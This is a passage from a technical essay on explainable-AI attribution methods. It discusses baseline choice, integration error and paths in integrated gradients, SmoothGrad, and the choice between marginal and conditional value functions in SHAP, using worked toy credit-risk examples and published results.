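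**Mean.** The average of the training data is a natural baseline for showing how an input differs from what is typical. It also tends to lie closer to the data than zero does. Morasso and colleagues cite work by Arras and colleagues in which the mean image and mean colour values gave better results than zero. However, an average may not match any real person. The average of the three baselines in the table above, for example, has 1.33 missed payments and 2.33 credit lines. Higgs and colleagues warn that a physical system may never reach its mean state, which could be a problem for a model trained only on realistic states. The mean can also be skewed towards the largest class in the data, so the model's prediction for it isn't necessarily neutral.

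Using a blurred copy of the image as the baseline removes fine detail but keeps the approximate colours, so a dark object isn't missed just because it is dark. Attributions are instead close to zero in areas that blurring hardly changes, such as a clear sky or the inside of a plain object. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that a related method, which gradually sharpens a blurred image, tends to emphasize edges. The user must also choose how much to blur, because with too little blurring the object remains recognizable in the baseline.

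A random noise baseline contains no object, and few of its pixels will match the input exactly. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) uses noise with the same mean and variance as the training recordings of brain activity, to preserve their general statistics but destroy the patterns over time. However, each draw gives a different baseline, so a new random seed changes what the attributions explain. Goh and colleagues add that uniform noise is as unlike an image network's training data as a black image is, and they doubt that any fixed baseline can be both consistent for all inputs and close to the data.

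The farthest-image baseline gives every pixel the allowed value farthest from its actual one, so no pixel can equal its baseline value. But the baseline still contains signal, because dark pixels become white and bright pixels black, which can leave the object's outline visible. The scores can also be very large. If both features in the toy model range from 0 to 10, the farthest baseline from (2, 6) is (10, 0). The missed payments then score −24 and the credit lines 36, for a risk of 12.

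### Expected gradients

Instead of choosing one baseline, a user can average the explanations for many. Erion and colleagues proposed expected gradients, which uses rows of the training data as baselines. For $n$ rows $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(n)}$,

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathrm{IG}_i\big(x;\, x^{(k)}\big)$$

The scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the rows, the same kind of reference that SHAP uses with background data. *FRInGe* (2026) reports that averaging makes the explanation less dependent on any particular baseline and more stable in practice. The paper also cites particle physics work where averaging over background events gave more meaningful attributions than a zero baseline. If the software draws a random sample of rows, the scores vary from run to run.

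Averaging the explanations from several baselines can give different scores from using the mean of those baselines as a single baseline. For the three baselines in the table, expected gradients, which averages the explanations, gives missed payments a score of 2.5 and credit lines 5.83. Ordinary integrated gradients with the mean baseline gives 2.78 and 6.11.

The average can also hide differences between baselines. The score of 2.5 for missed payments is the average of 6, 5.5 and −4, so a reader who sees only the 2.5 wouldn't know that the sign depends on the baseline.

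Averaging over several baselines can still give an important feature a score of zero. Suppose the baselines are (1, 3) and (3, 3). The applicant's missed payments score 4.5 against the first and −4.5 against the second, so their average score is zero. If a model is linear, expected gradients gives zero to any feature whose value equals its average across the baselines, however important that feature is to the model.

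*Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) found that expected gradients often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background in images. This seems plausible, because a randomly chosen baseline photograph usually differs from the photograph being explained in its background as well as its object. The background differences may change the network's output somewhere along the path even if the background has little effect on the final prediction.

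### Choosing a baseline by its prediction

Morasso and colleagues propose a baseline on the decision boundary, where a two-class model gives each class a probability of one half. They want it to be neutral to the model, lie within the data and be as close as possible to the explained input. A nearby baseline also avoids paths that cross the boundary several times and collect slopes from unrelated parts of it.

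Their algorithm searches for candidate baselines on the boundary by moving an example towards a randomly chosen member of the class with the lower predicted probability. It takes larger steps when the prediction is farther from one half, and repeats the process until the two classes are equally likely. The user then selects the closest candidate. In a test with two features, a baseline inside the data and on the boundary gave only positive scores, while one outside the data gave both positive and negative scores. All their tests used synthetic data, including simulated brain images, so it is unclear how well the procedure works on real data.

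The closest point also depends on the units of the features. Suppose the lender refuses applicants with a risk above 6. If one missed payment counts as the same distance as one credit line, the closest point on the boundary to (2, 6) is about (1.03, 5.83), and the scores are 5.74 for missed payments and 0.26 for credit lines. If one missed payment counts as the same distance as three credit lines, the closest point is about (1.41, 4.24), and both features score 3. Both baselines have a risk of 6, so neutrality is no reason to choose one over the other.

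Morasso and colleagues regard the positive scores as an advantage, because they want the sign to have a clear meaning. A baseline close to the boundary helps an applicant who wants to know what small change would reverse a refusal, but it isn't suited to showing what already counts in the applicant's favour. A feature that lowers the risk may still get a positive score, because the nearest acceptable applicant is slightly better on that feature too.

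The baseline can also come from a different class. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains classifications of tissue slides by comparing tumour slides with patches from slides without tumours. It argues against sampling from all slides because the baseline may then belong to the same class as the input, which makes the explanation less informative about the difference between classes. Slides without tumours are a sensible reference for a pathologist who wants to know what distinguishes a slide from healthy tissue, but they would be less useful for explaining why the network diagnosed one type of tumour and not another.

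### Baselines for text

A network represents a word, or part of one, by a list of numbers called an embedding. Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small values, so an all-zero embedding is the extreme case of an unimportant word. No text produces this baseline, but they found that it worked well.

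In one test, a network predicted what type of answer a question called for. Integrated gradients correctly highlighted "how many" as a sign of a numerical answer. It also showed that the network mistakenly treated the name "charles" as evidence for a yes-or-no question. For a translation network, the baseline set all embeddings to zero except those of the markers for the start and end of the sentence. This kept the structure of the input but removed its words.

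These examples date from 2017. The argument about small embeddings may be weaker for current language models, because many of these models rescale the embeddings before the first layer processes them. The size of an embedding therefore matters less than it did in older networks.

Instead of zeros, the baseline can use padding tokens, the filler that software adds to make texts equally long. These are valid tokens that represent the absence of a word. However, models normally use an attention mask to ignore padding. If the user replaces every word with padding but leaves the mask unchanged, the model processes the padding as text, which it may never have done in training. If the user updates the mask to exclude the padding, there may be no text left to process. With either zeros or padding, the points along the path mix embeddings and don't correspond to any sentence.

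### Evidence from image networks

Kim and colleagues tested three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs with ResNet18, a common image network. They measured faithfulness with DiffID, which adds pixels in order of their scores and records the network's confidence, then does the same while removing pixels. The final score is the difference between the two results, and higher is better. They also tested Guided IG and their own Spectral IG, both of which replace the straight line with a different path.

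| Method | Zero baseline | Mean baseline | Blurred baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Replacing the zero baseline with a blurred image nearly doubled the DiffID score of ordinary integrated gradients. But each method had a different best baseline, so this result doesn't support recommending blur in general. The baseline also affected which method scored higher. With a zero baseline, Guided IG scored well above ordinary integrated gradients, but with a blurred baseline it scored slightly below.

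In the main comparison by Kim and colleagues, Blur IG, which starts from a blurred image, scored 0.312, while integrated gradients with a black baseline scored 0.159. Integrated gradients reached 0.304 with a blurred baseline, so much of Blur IG's apparent advantage may come from the starting image. This test covers only one network, and Kim and colleagues have an interest in showing that their own method is less sensitive to the baseline.

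Goh and colleagues compared a black baseline with a random-noise baseline on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They replaced the highest-scoring regions with noise and measured how much of the network's output remained, so lower values are better. The noise baseline reduced this measure from 23.63 to 21.51 for the DenseNet121 network and from 22.87 to 21.05 for ResNet152. Averaging the scores from twenty noise baselines instead of using one made the heatmaps smoother but had almost no further effect on the measure. The test may favour the noise baseline because it also replaces pixels with noise.

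Both experiments measure faithfulness averaged over many images. They are good evidence that the baseline matters, but they don't measure setting sensitivity, which would require comparing the heatmaps for the same photograph.

### Is dependence on the baseline a defect?

Higgs and colleagues, citing earlier work by Mamalakis and colleagues, say that an explicit baseline can be an advantage because it makes clear which question is being asked. On this view, the three explanations in the toy model don't contradict each other, because they explain different quantities (differences of 12, 7 and 6) and different comparisons need not give the same scores. Sundararajan and colleagues make the related point that when people explain an event by its cause, they implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without that cause.

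Some methods choose a baseline to make a specific comparison. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) adapt integrated gradients to concepts such as stripes. One of their baselines removes a concept from the network's internal representation of an image, so the user knows exactly what is being compared. They expect the best baseline to differ between applications.

One objection is that users rarely know which question their baseline corresponds to. *GANMEX*, a 2021 paper on explaining why a classifier prefers one class to another, says that baseline selection is typically an afterthought and that most methods use a uniform value by default. With the engineer's shifted data, a user could intend to compare an applicant with someone who has no credit record but actually compare them with someone who has missed three payments.

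I think the defence works when someone wants a comparison with a particular baseline, such as healthy tissue, the usual weather for the date or an applicant whom the lender would narrowly accept. It is much less convincing for black, grey, blurred and noisy images, because researchers usually choose each of them to represent an image with no information. If these four baselines produce different heatmaps, the researcher has four answers to the same question. Some of the differences may also come from how the network behaves on unrealistic images along the path, which isn't what the researcher wanted to know.

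Even with a suitable baseline, an attribution is hard to interpret if the reader doesn't know what the baseline is. The score of −4 for missed payments makes sense if the lender says that the reference applicant missed three. Otherwise, the applicant could reasonably conclude that missing two payments had helped.

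## Integration steps, path and added noise in integrated gradients

Besides a baseline, a user of integrated gradients must choose a path from the baseline to the input and a number of integration steps. The path is part of what defines the quantity being estimated, while the number of steps affects only the estimation error. Some users also average the scores over noisy copies of the input. The amount of noise then changes the quantity being estimated, and the number of copies affects only the error.

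### From an integral to a sum

The original formula of Sundararajan and colleagues divides the straight line into $m$ equal steps, takes the gradient at the end of each step and averages:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

The sum treats the gradient as constant within each step. For example, suppose a model has one feature, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, and the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. By completeness, the true score is $1 - e^{-5} \approx 0.993$. The slope starts at 5 and falls quickly. With five steps, the first gradient is taken at $x = 0.2$, where the slope has already fallen to 1.84, so the sum misses most of the steep part and gives 0.578. With 50 steps it gives 0.944, still 5% too low.

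Other rules place or weight the points differently:

| Rule | Where it takes the gradient | 5 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right endpoint | End of each step | 0.578 | 0.944 |
| Left endpoint | Start of each step | 1.571 | 1.044 |
| Trapezoidal | Average of both ends | 1.075 | 0.994 |
| Midpoint | Middle of each step | 0.953 | 0.993 |
| Gauss–Legendre | Unevenly spaced points with unequal weights | 0.993 | 0.993 |

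The Gauss–Legendre rule chooses its points and weights so that $m$ points integrate any polynomial of degree up to $2m - 1$ exactly. The slope in this example is so smooth that five points leave an error of about 0.000002. Captum uses this rule by default and describes it as the fastest of the five rules it offers. Xplique, another explanation library, uses the trapezoidal rule.

For the right-endpoint rule, *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) gives an upper bound on the error in the total over all features. Applied to a straight line, it is

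$$\frac{L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert^2}{2m}$$

where $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change along the line. Doubling the steps halves this bound. The corresponding bound for the trapezoidal rule, which *IGU-LoRA* (2026) uses, falls with the square of the number of steps.

Both bounds assume that the gradient changes smoothly, which isn't true of many networks. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the gradient of a network built from such units is constant over stretches of the input and jumps between them. Suppose a model's output is 0 up to $x = 0.51$, rises in a straight line to 1 at $x = 0.53$ and stays there. For baseline 0 and input 1, the true score is 1. Right-endpoint sums with 10, 20 or 30 steps have no point inside the rise and give 0. With 25 steps, one point falls inside it and the score is 2, because the sum applies the slope of 50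 to a step twice as wide as the rise. Gauss–Legendre with 50 points, Captum's default, gives 1.55.

### The completeness gap

The user cannot usually see such an error in a single score, but can check the total. The completeness gap is

$$\delta = \left|\,\sum_{i=1}^{d} \widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i(x) - \big(f(x) - f(x')\big)\right|$$

and needs only two extra predictions. In the model with the narrow rise, a score of 0 leaves a gap of 1, so the check catches the error immediately. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap equals the numerical error in the total over all features.

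This result doesn't show how the error divides among the features. For example, when all three features of the model $f(x) = e^{-5x_2} - e^{-5x_1} + 0.8\,x_3$ move from 0 to 1, the exact scores for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 0.993, −0.993 and 0.8. A five-step right-endpoint sum gives 0.578, −0.578 and 0.8. The first two errors cancel, so the gap is zero, but $x_3$ now ranks first by magnitude instead of last. The gap is therefore only a lower bound on the combined error of the individual scores, as Swain and Singhi (2024) point out in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*.

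Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured how wrong the scores can be even when their total is approximately right. They used three ReLU networks trained on CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs. Their algorithm finds every point on the straight line where the gradient jumps. One gradient from each piece in between, multiplied by the length of the piece, then gives the exact scores. For each test image they also computed an ordinary left-endpoint sum, with enough steps for the scores to add up to approximately the right total, which is when users are usually advised to stop adding steps. The mean relative error of these approximations against the exact scores was about 25% for the small network, 24% for the medium one and 45% for the large one.

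Doubling the number of steps and comparing the scores feature by feature is a useful second check alongside the gap. In the three-feature model, the score for $x_1$ rises from 0.578 with five steps to 0.766 with ten, so five were too few. But this check can fail too. In the model with the narrow rise, 10 and 20 steps both give 0, and the problem shows up only in the gap.

The gap also needs checking for each explanation. On a dataset with 6,941 features, *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports a median gap of 0.0033 for ordinary integrated gradients, but the largest of the 25,450 gaps was about 211,000 times the smallest. Some of that range probably comes from gaps that are almost zero by chance, but a step count that works for a typical input may still fail for another. Captum can return the gap for each input.

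### How many steps deep networks need

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the total within 5%, and advised users to add steps if the gap was larger. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for their highly nonlinear translation network.

Later measurements suggest that the lower end of the range is too low for image networks. Swain and Singhi computed the relative gap for InceptionV3, a deep image classifier, on about 40,000 ImageNet photographs. The gap averaged 70.8% with 16 steps, 37.4% with 32, 16.6% with 64 and 6.6% with 128. At that rate of improvement, 300 steps would probably meet the 5% standard, but 20 or 30 would leave a gap far above it.

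Sotoudeh and Thakur used a stricter standard, requiring the scores themselves to be within 5% of the exact ones. The left-endpoint rule needed an average of 137, 150 and 269 steps for their three networks, and the trapezoidal rule needed 92, 92 and 223. These averages leave out images that needed more than 1,000 steps, so they somewhat understate the number required. The trapezoidal rule also did worse than the endpoint rules on some images. Neither study tested Gauss–Legendre, so the results don't show directly whether Captum's default of 50 points is enough.

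Much of the difficulty comes from where the gradient changes. Swain and Singhi found that InceptionV3's gradients change fastest about a tenth of the way from a black image to a photograph, when the picture becomes bright enough for the network to recognize something. They used 200 images to estimate where the changes occur, then placed more points there for all the other images. This reduced the relative gap from 70.8% to 40.4% with 16 points, but made almost no difference with 128. Moving the points along the same path doesn't change the integral being estimated, so any effect on the scores is a change in estimation error.

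Another way to save computation is to use many steps only for the difficult cases. *XU-RS* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a language model with 128 reference inputs, using 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five. This takes 73,216 gradient evaluations, compared with 262,144 if all the inputs used 2,048 points. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) also uses a large step count, with 512 steps for a vision transformer.

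### Changing the path

The straight line is one of many paths from the baseline to the input, and each path defines a different attribution method. All of these methods satisfy completeness, so a user cannot tell from a small completeness gap whether the chosen path is suitable.

In the toy model of credit risk, the straight line from the baseline (3, 2) to the applicant at (2, 6) gives missed payments a score of −4 and credit lines a score of 10. If the path instead changes missed payments first, they fall from 3 to 2 while there are 2 credit lines, which lowers the risk by 2. The credit lines then rise from 2 to 6 with 2 missed payments, which adds 8. In the opposite order, missed payments score −6 and credit lines score 12. All three explanations are exact, and the scores in each add up to 6.

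Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line from the baseline to the input because it is the simplest path and treats interchangeable features equally. If swapping two features never changes the model's output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get the same score. They prove that no other path guarantees this, as long as the path doesn't depend on the model. But the straight line ignores the model and the data. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) gives examples from banks' forecasts of credit losses, where two runs may differ in the loans they cover or the version of the model they use. A point halfway between two versions of a model may not correspond to anything that could exist.

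The straight path also tends to give speckled heatmaps for images. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) examined a photograph for which the network's output hardly changed after the first 30% of the path, although the gradients remained large. Many of these gradients belonged to irrelevant pixels and pointed in similar directions from step to step, so they accumulated instead of cancelling. This speckle is part of the exact integral, so extra steps only reproduce it more accurately. *IDGI* (2023) also distinguishes such noise from numerical error. Swain and Singhi blame inaccurate sums for much of the noise. Both explanations can be true, and a user can tell them apart for a given image by adding steps until the scores settle, because any speckle that remains is part of the integral.

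**Guided path.** Kapishnikov and colleagues try to avoid large irrelevant gradients by using the model's gradients to choose the path. At each step, their method moves only the 10% of unfinished pixels with the smallest absolute gradients towards their final values. In the toy example, a version that moves one feature at a time would change missed payments first, because its slope of 2 is smaller than the slope of 3 for credit lines, and would return −2 and 8.

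The guided path that Kapishnikov and colleagues define keeps completeness and gives interchangeable features equal scores, because their gradients are equal and they move together. But the path depends on the model, so the scores for the sum of two models may not equal the sum of their separate scores, although they would on a fixed path. The software must also compute the steps for one image in sequence, because each step depends on the last. The user can keep the path closer to the straight line by adding anchors, which are points on the line that the path must pass through. More anchors bring the result closer to ordinary integrated gradients, so the number of anchors also changes the target.

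The guided path is also hard to integrate accurately. In Swain and Singhi's test, its relative gap was 78.6% with 16 steps and still 61.2% with 128. Changing the number of steps can change the path itself. A cleaner heatmap from this method can still be far from the exact integral.

**Blur path.** The blur method starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. The intermediate images aren't just darker versions of the photograph, and the user doesn't have to choose a baseline colour. But the method changes the baseline as well as the path, and it needs data in which neighbouring values are related, so it has no obvious equivalent for a loan application. Most of the sharpening happens late, and Swain and Singhi found that InceptionV3's gradients change fastest about 80% of the way along. With 128 equally spaced points, the relative gap was 11.4%, compared with 6.6%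 for the straight line. Better placement helped more on the blur path, where 16 well-placed points gave about the same gap as 64 equally spaced ones.

**Spectral path.** Kim and colleagues use singular value decomposition to break the difference between the image and the baseline into simple patterns. The path adds the largest patterns first, so broad shapes usually appear before fine texture. A setting $\omega$ controls how much these additions overlap. At $\omega = 1$ the path is the straight line, and near 0 it adds the patterns one after another. Kim and colleagues use 0.4.

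This path does not depend on the model, and it satisfies completeness. It loses the general guarantee for interchangeable features but keeps a geometric one. If rotating an image by 90° never changes the model's output, rotating both the image and the baseline rotates the heatmap. The path can also give a nonzero score to a pixel that equals its baseline value, which the straight line never does. For example, suppose three pixels of a two-by-two image differ from the baseline by 1 and the fourth equals it. The largest pattern alone moves the fourth pixel by about 0.45, and the second pattern moves it back. If the gradient changes in between, the two contributions may not cancel.

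Kim and colleagues stress that the mathematical argument for their path is about how well it preserves the image difference, not whether the scores are faithful to the model. They treat faithfulness as an empirical question and report better results than existing path methods on several image datasets.

### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad is a technique for reducing speckle that works with any gradient-based method. It adds random noise to the input many times, explains each noisy copy and averages the results. In the form that Goh and colleagues give,

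$$\bar{\phi}_i(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \phi_i\big(x + \varepsilon^{(n)}\big), \qquad \varepsilon^{(n)} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $N$ the number of copies.

The noise level changes the value that the average gradient approaches as more noisy copies are used. The earlier example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ has a slope of 1 below $x = 1$ and is flat above it, so its ordinary gradient at $x = 2$ is 0. With noise, the average gradient approaches the probability that a noisy copy falls below 1, which is 0.02 for $\sigma = 0.5$, 0.16 for $\sigma = 1$ and 0.31 for $\sigma = 2$. The number of copies, $N$, affects only how closely a run approaches these values. The typical error is inversely proportional to $\sqrt{N}$, so for $\sigma = 1$ it is 0.07 with 25 copies and 0.02 with 400.

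Averaging integrated gradients in this way also changes the sum of the scores to the average prediction for the noisy copies minus the baseline prediction. For $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, a noise level of 0.5 lowers the exact score from 0.993 to 0.847. More steps or copies can't close this gap between the smoothed score and the original prediction. Averaging also doesn't correct a poorly approximated integral, because every copy may have an error in the same direction. It also takes a lot of computation, since 50 copies with 50 steps each require 2,500 gradients.

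The noise level is difficult to choose because, according to Goh and colleagues, too little leaves the heatmap noisy and too much makes it irrelevant to the image. They explain that a deep network's gradients can fluctuate almost like random noise between nearby inputs, so the copies must be far enough apart for these fluctuations to average out. Their variant, SmoothTaylor, needs no fixed baseline and averages over 100 to 200 random points around the input. They tried noise levels of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on normalized pixel values, then used an algorithm to choose a level for each image. The algorithm can select for either a smoother heatmap or a larger drop in the network's output when noise replaces the highest-scoring regions. Goh and colleagues report large improvements over a constant level, but heatmaps for two images may then use different noise levels and so have different targets.

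## The background data and the value function in SHAP

Integrated gradients requires the user to choose one baseline. SHAP instead requires the user to choose which rows serve as background data and whether the values that fill in for absent features should depend on the values of the present ones. Both choices help define the quantity that SHAP estimates.

### Three value functions

For a coalition $S$, let $x_S$ be the explained applicant's own values for the features in $S$, and let $\bar S$ be the set of absent features. The single-reference value function takes the absent values from one row $x'$:

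$$v_{\text{ref}}(S) = f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S})$$

The marginal value function does this with each of $n$ background rows $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(n)}$ and averages the predictions:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f\big(x_S,\, x^{(k)}_{\bar S}\big)$$

The conditional value function is the average prediction for people who share the applicant's values for the present features:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

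Here $X$ is a randomly chosen member of the population. Suppose the only feature in $S$ is the applicant's age, which is 60. The marginal function changes everyone's age in the background data to 60, including that of 22-year-olds, and leaves the rest of their records unchanged. The conditional function averages the predictions for people who really are 60.

The marginal value function takes all the absent features' values from the same background row, so these features keep their dependence on each other and lose only their dependence on the present features (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026, *QuadraSHAP*). *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) also lists a variant that draws each absent feature's value separately, which removes all dependence.

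### Marginal scores as an average over rows

The Shapley formula only subtracts coalition values from each other and takes a weighted sum of the differences. It therefore makes no difference whether we average the coalition values over the background rows first, or calculate the scores for each row and then average those:

$$\phi_i^{\text{marg}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\phi_i^{\text{ref}}\big(x;\, x^{(k)}\big)$$

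In the toy credit-risk model, single-reference SHAP gives the applicant at (2, 6) the same scores as integrated gradients, because the model is a product of two features. Against the row (1, 5), missed payments score 5.5 and credit lines score 1.5. Against (3, 2), missed payments score −4 and credit lines score 10.

When the background contains both rows, the average risk is 5.5 with neither feature present, 7 with only the applicant's missed payments, 12 with only the applicant's credit lines, and 12 with both. The Shapley value of missed payments is half of (7 − 5.5) plus half of (12 − 12), which is 0.75. For credit lines it is half of (12 − 5.5) plus half of (12 − 7), which is 5.75. These values are the averages of the single-reference scores, and neither row alone produces them. As with expected gradients, averaging hides the change of sign between the two rows.

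If the software drew each absent feature separately, the background would also include the combinations (1, 2) and (3, 5). The average risk would rise from 5.5 to 7, and the scores would become 0 and 5. A single reference row with the average values, (2, 3.5), also gives 0 and 5 in this model. With the same two people in the background, the score for missed payments is therefore 0.75 or 0, depending on how the software combines their records.

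### Choosing the comparison group

Suppose the lender approves applicants with a risk of 6 or less and has five other applicants on file: (1, 5), (3, 2), (2, 7), (4, 4) and (3, 6). Their risks are 5, 6, 14, 16 and 18. The table shows the exact marginal scores for the applicant at (2, 6) with four backgrounds. "Similar" applicants differ from this applicant by at most one missed payment and at most one credit line.

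| Background | Average risk | Score for missed payments | Score for credit lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five applicants | 11.8 | −2.9 | 3.1 |
| The two approved applicants | 5.5 | 0.75 | 5.75 |
| The three similar applicants | 12.3 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Median row, (3, 5) | 15 | −5.5 | 2.5 |

With all five applicants as background, the scores account for the difference between this applicant's risk (12) and the average (11.8). The difference is small only because the applicant has missed fewer payments than most but has more credit lines, and these two effects nearly cancel.

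The approved applicants are a more natural comparison for someone the lender has refused. With them as the background, missed payments count slightly against the applicant, and almost all of the difference comes from the credit lines. With the similar applicants as the background, both scores are close to zero, because people with nearly the same record have nearly the same risk on average. This comparison is of little use to a refused applicant, but it could help a reviewer check whether the model treats an applicant differently from people like them.

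The median row is fast to use because it needs only one prediction per coalition. However, it takes the median of each column separately, and none of the five applicants has that combination of values. Its risk of 15 is also higher than both the average and the median risk on file.

In *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, Hentschel (2026) argues that the question an analyst is asking should determine the background. The paper cites Merrick and Taly's *The Explanation Game* (2020) for the point that the background fixes which counterfactual a Shapley attribution describes. Analysts commonly use the full training data, a random subsample or cluster centres. According to Hentschel, analysts choose these backgrounds because they are representative or save computation, and seldom because they match a particular question.

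Hentschel proposes a method for explaining why a prediction differs from the model's average prediction. It uses a background of real rows for which the model predicts roughly that average. The algorithm first takes a fixed number of rows with predictions closest to the average. It then shifts this window up or down until the mean prediction of the selected rows is as close to the average as possible. The selection isn't random, so repeated analyses use the same background. The user can also centre the window on another value, such as the threshold for approval.

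The full training data has the same average prediction, but it can give different scores. For example, a background of (0, 4) and (3, 4) has risks of 0 and 12, and a background of (3, 2) and (1, 6) has two risks of 6. Both average 6, so the scores must add up to 6 either way. The first background gives missed payments 2.5 and credit lines 3.5, while the second gives them 1 and 5. Hentschel prefers the second kind of background because each person in it is an example of the outcome the applicant is being compared with.

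This method needs enough rows with suitable predictions. None of the five applicants on file has a risk between 6 and 14, so any background centred on 11.8 has to include people well above or below it. Hentschel recommends reporting the number of rows and their average prediction so that readers can judge how well the data support the comparison. For a model with several classes, Hentschel uses one background for all of them. Separate backgrounds would mean comparing the applicant with different people for each class.

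A background matched to the question may not make explanations easier to understand. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues showed explanations based on eight definitions of the Shapley value to 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, and collected 3,735 case reviews. One definition used only background rows with particular model outputs, much like the approved applicants above. The odds that a reviewer rated its explanations as clear were about a third below the average for all explanations. The variant that draws each absent feature separately did best, with odds 52% above average. No definition reliably improved the accuracy of the reviewers' decisions. But Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used the same screen layout for every definition, so they did not test whether the filtered background would be clearer with a display designed around the comparison group.

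By default, SHAP uses at most 100 background rows, so it can also drop rows from a carefully chosen group. Since version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, SHAP has logged a message when it takes a subsample.

### A score for a feature the model never uses

The choice between the marginal and conditional value functions matters even with the same comparison group. For example, a model might predict a risk of 10 for anyone who has missed a payment and 0 for everyone else. The data also has a column recording whether the lender has sent the person a reminder letter, but the model never uses this column.

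The population has ten people. Four have missed a payment and received a letter, and four have neither missed a payment nor received a letter. One has missed a payment but received no letter, and one has missed no payment but received a letter by mistake. The applicant has missed a payment and received a letter.

| Present features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
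| Missed payment | 10 | 10 |
| Letter | 5 | 8 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |
| **Score for missed payment** | **5** | **3.5** |
| **Score for letter** | **0** | **1.5** |

The two columns differ only when the letter is the one feature present. For the marginal value, we give all ten people a letter, which changes none of their predictions, so the average stays at 5. For the conditional value, we consider only the five people who actually received a letter. Four of them have missed a payment, so their average risk is 8. The letter scores 1.5 under the conditional value because it carries information about the prediction, although it doesn't affect the prediction.

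This doesn't violate Shapley's rule for irrelevant players. Olsen and Christensen (2026) state the rule in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* as requiring a feature to score zero if adding it never changes a coalition's value. Under the conditional value function, adding the letter to the empty coalition raises the value from 5 to 8, so the rule doesn't apply. Both sets of scores satisfy all of Shapley's axioms, so we can't use the axioms to decide which value function is right.

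The conditional scores are especially misleading for the person who received a letter by mistake. The model predicts a risk of 0 for this person, and the scores are −6.5 for having no missed payment and 1.5 for the letter. Given these scores, the person could reasonably ask the lender to delete the letter from the record, but deleting it wouldn't change the prediction.

Conditional scores also depend on which columns are in the table. If the lender always sent a letter after a missed payment and never otherwise, the missed payment and the letter would score 2.5 each. If the table had no column for letters, the missed payment would score 5, even though the model would be the same.

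### The dispute over correlated features

Gnasso (2026) summarizes the main positions in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*. Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal form because it describes how intervening on the inputs changes the prediction function's output. A model is a program, so its user can change one input and leave the others alone, however closely the inputs are correlated in the population. If changing an input never affects the output, its marginal score is zero.

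This argument is about the model's inputs. It doesn't show what would happen if an applicant started to earn more, because their savings and spending would probably change too. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions describe causes in the real world only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state these assumptions.

Aas et al. and Frye et al. favour the conditional form because it accounts for the dependence between features. The marginal form combines values from different people, and some of the resulting records are impossible. For example, combining a 60-year-old applicant's 38 years of work experience with the age in a 22-year-old's background row produces a 22-year-old with 38 years of experience. The model has never been trained on such a person, so its prediction may be arbitrary, but the marginal scores depend on that prediction.

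A change to the example with reminder letters shows how much this can matter. Suppose that half of the applicants have missed a payment, and that the lender sends a letter to all of them and no one else. Suppose also that the lender changes the model to predict a risk of 40 for anyone who has a letter but no missed payment. No real applicant has this combination, so every prediction the lender has made stays the same. But the marginal scores for someone with a missed payment and a letter change from 5 and 0 to −5 and 10. According to the new scores, the missed payment lowers the risk and only the letter raises it. The conditional scores are 2.5 and 2.5 for both models.

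Someone who prefers the marginal form could reply that the new scores show a real fault. If a clerk sends a letter by mistake, the model will give the recipient a risk of 40, and the conditional scores would not show this. The disagreement is partly about whether an explanation should cover the model's behaviour on inputs that don't occur. An engineer testing the model before release would want to know about the fault, but it is a distraction for an applicant with an ordinary record.

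The conditional form is better than the marginal form for detecting proxies, which might matter to a reviewer looking for indirect discrimination. If a model doesn't use applicants' sex but uses a feature strongly correlated with it, sex scores zero under the marginal form but usually gets a nonzero score under the conditional form. However, a nonzero score is weak evidence, because if the model uses income, almost any feature correlated with income will get one.

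Gnasso concludes that the two forms have different targets and that neither is always preferable. In this view, the conditional form suits someone who wants to know which features carry information about the prediction in the population that produced the data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen and colleagues similarly argue that the choice depends on the purpose of the explanation.

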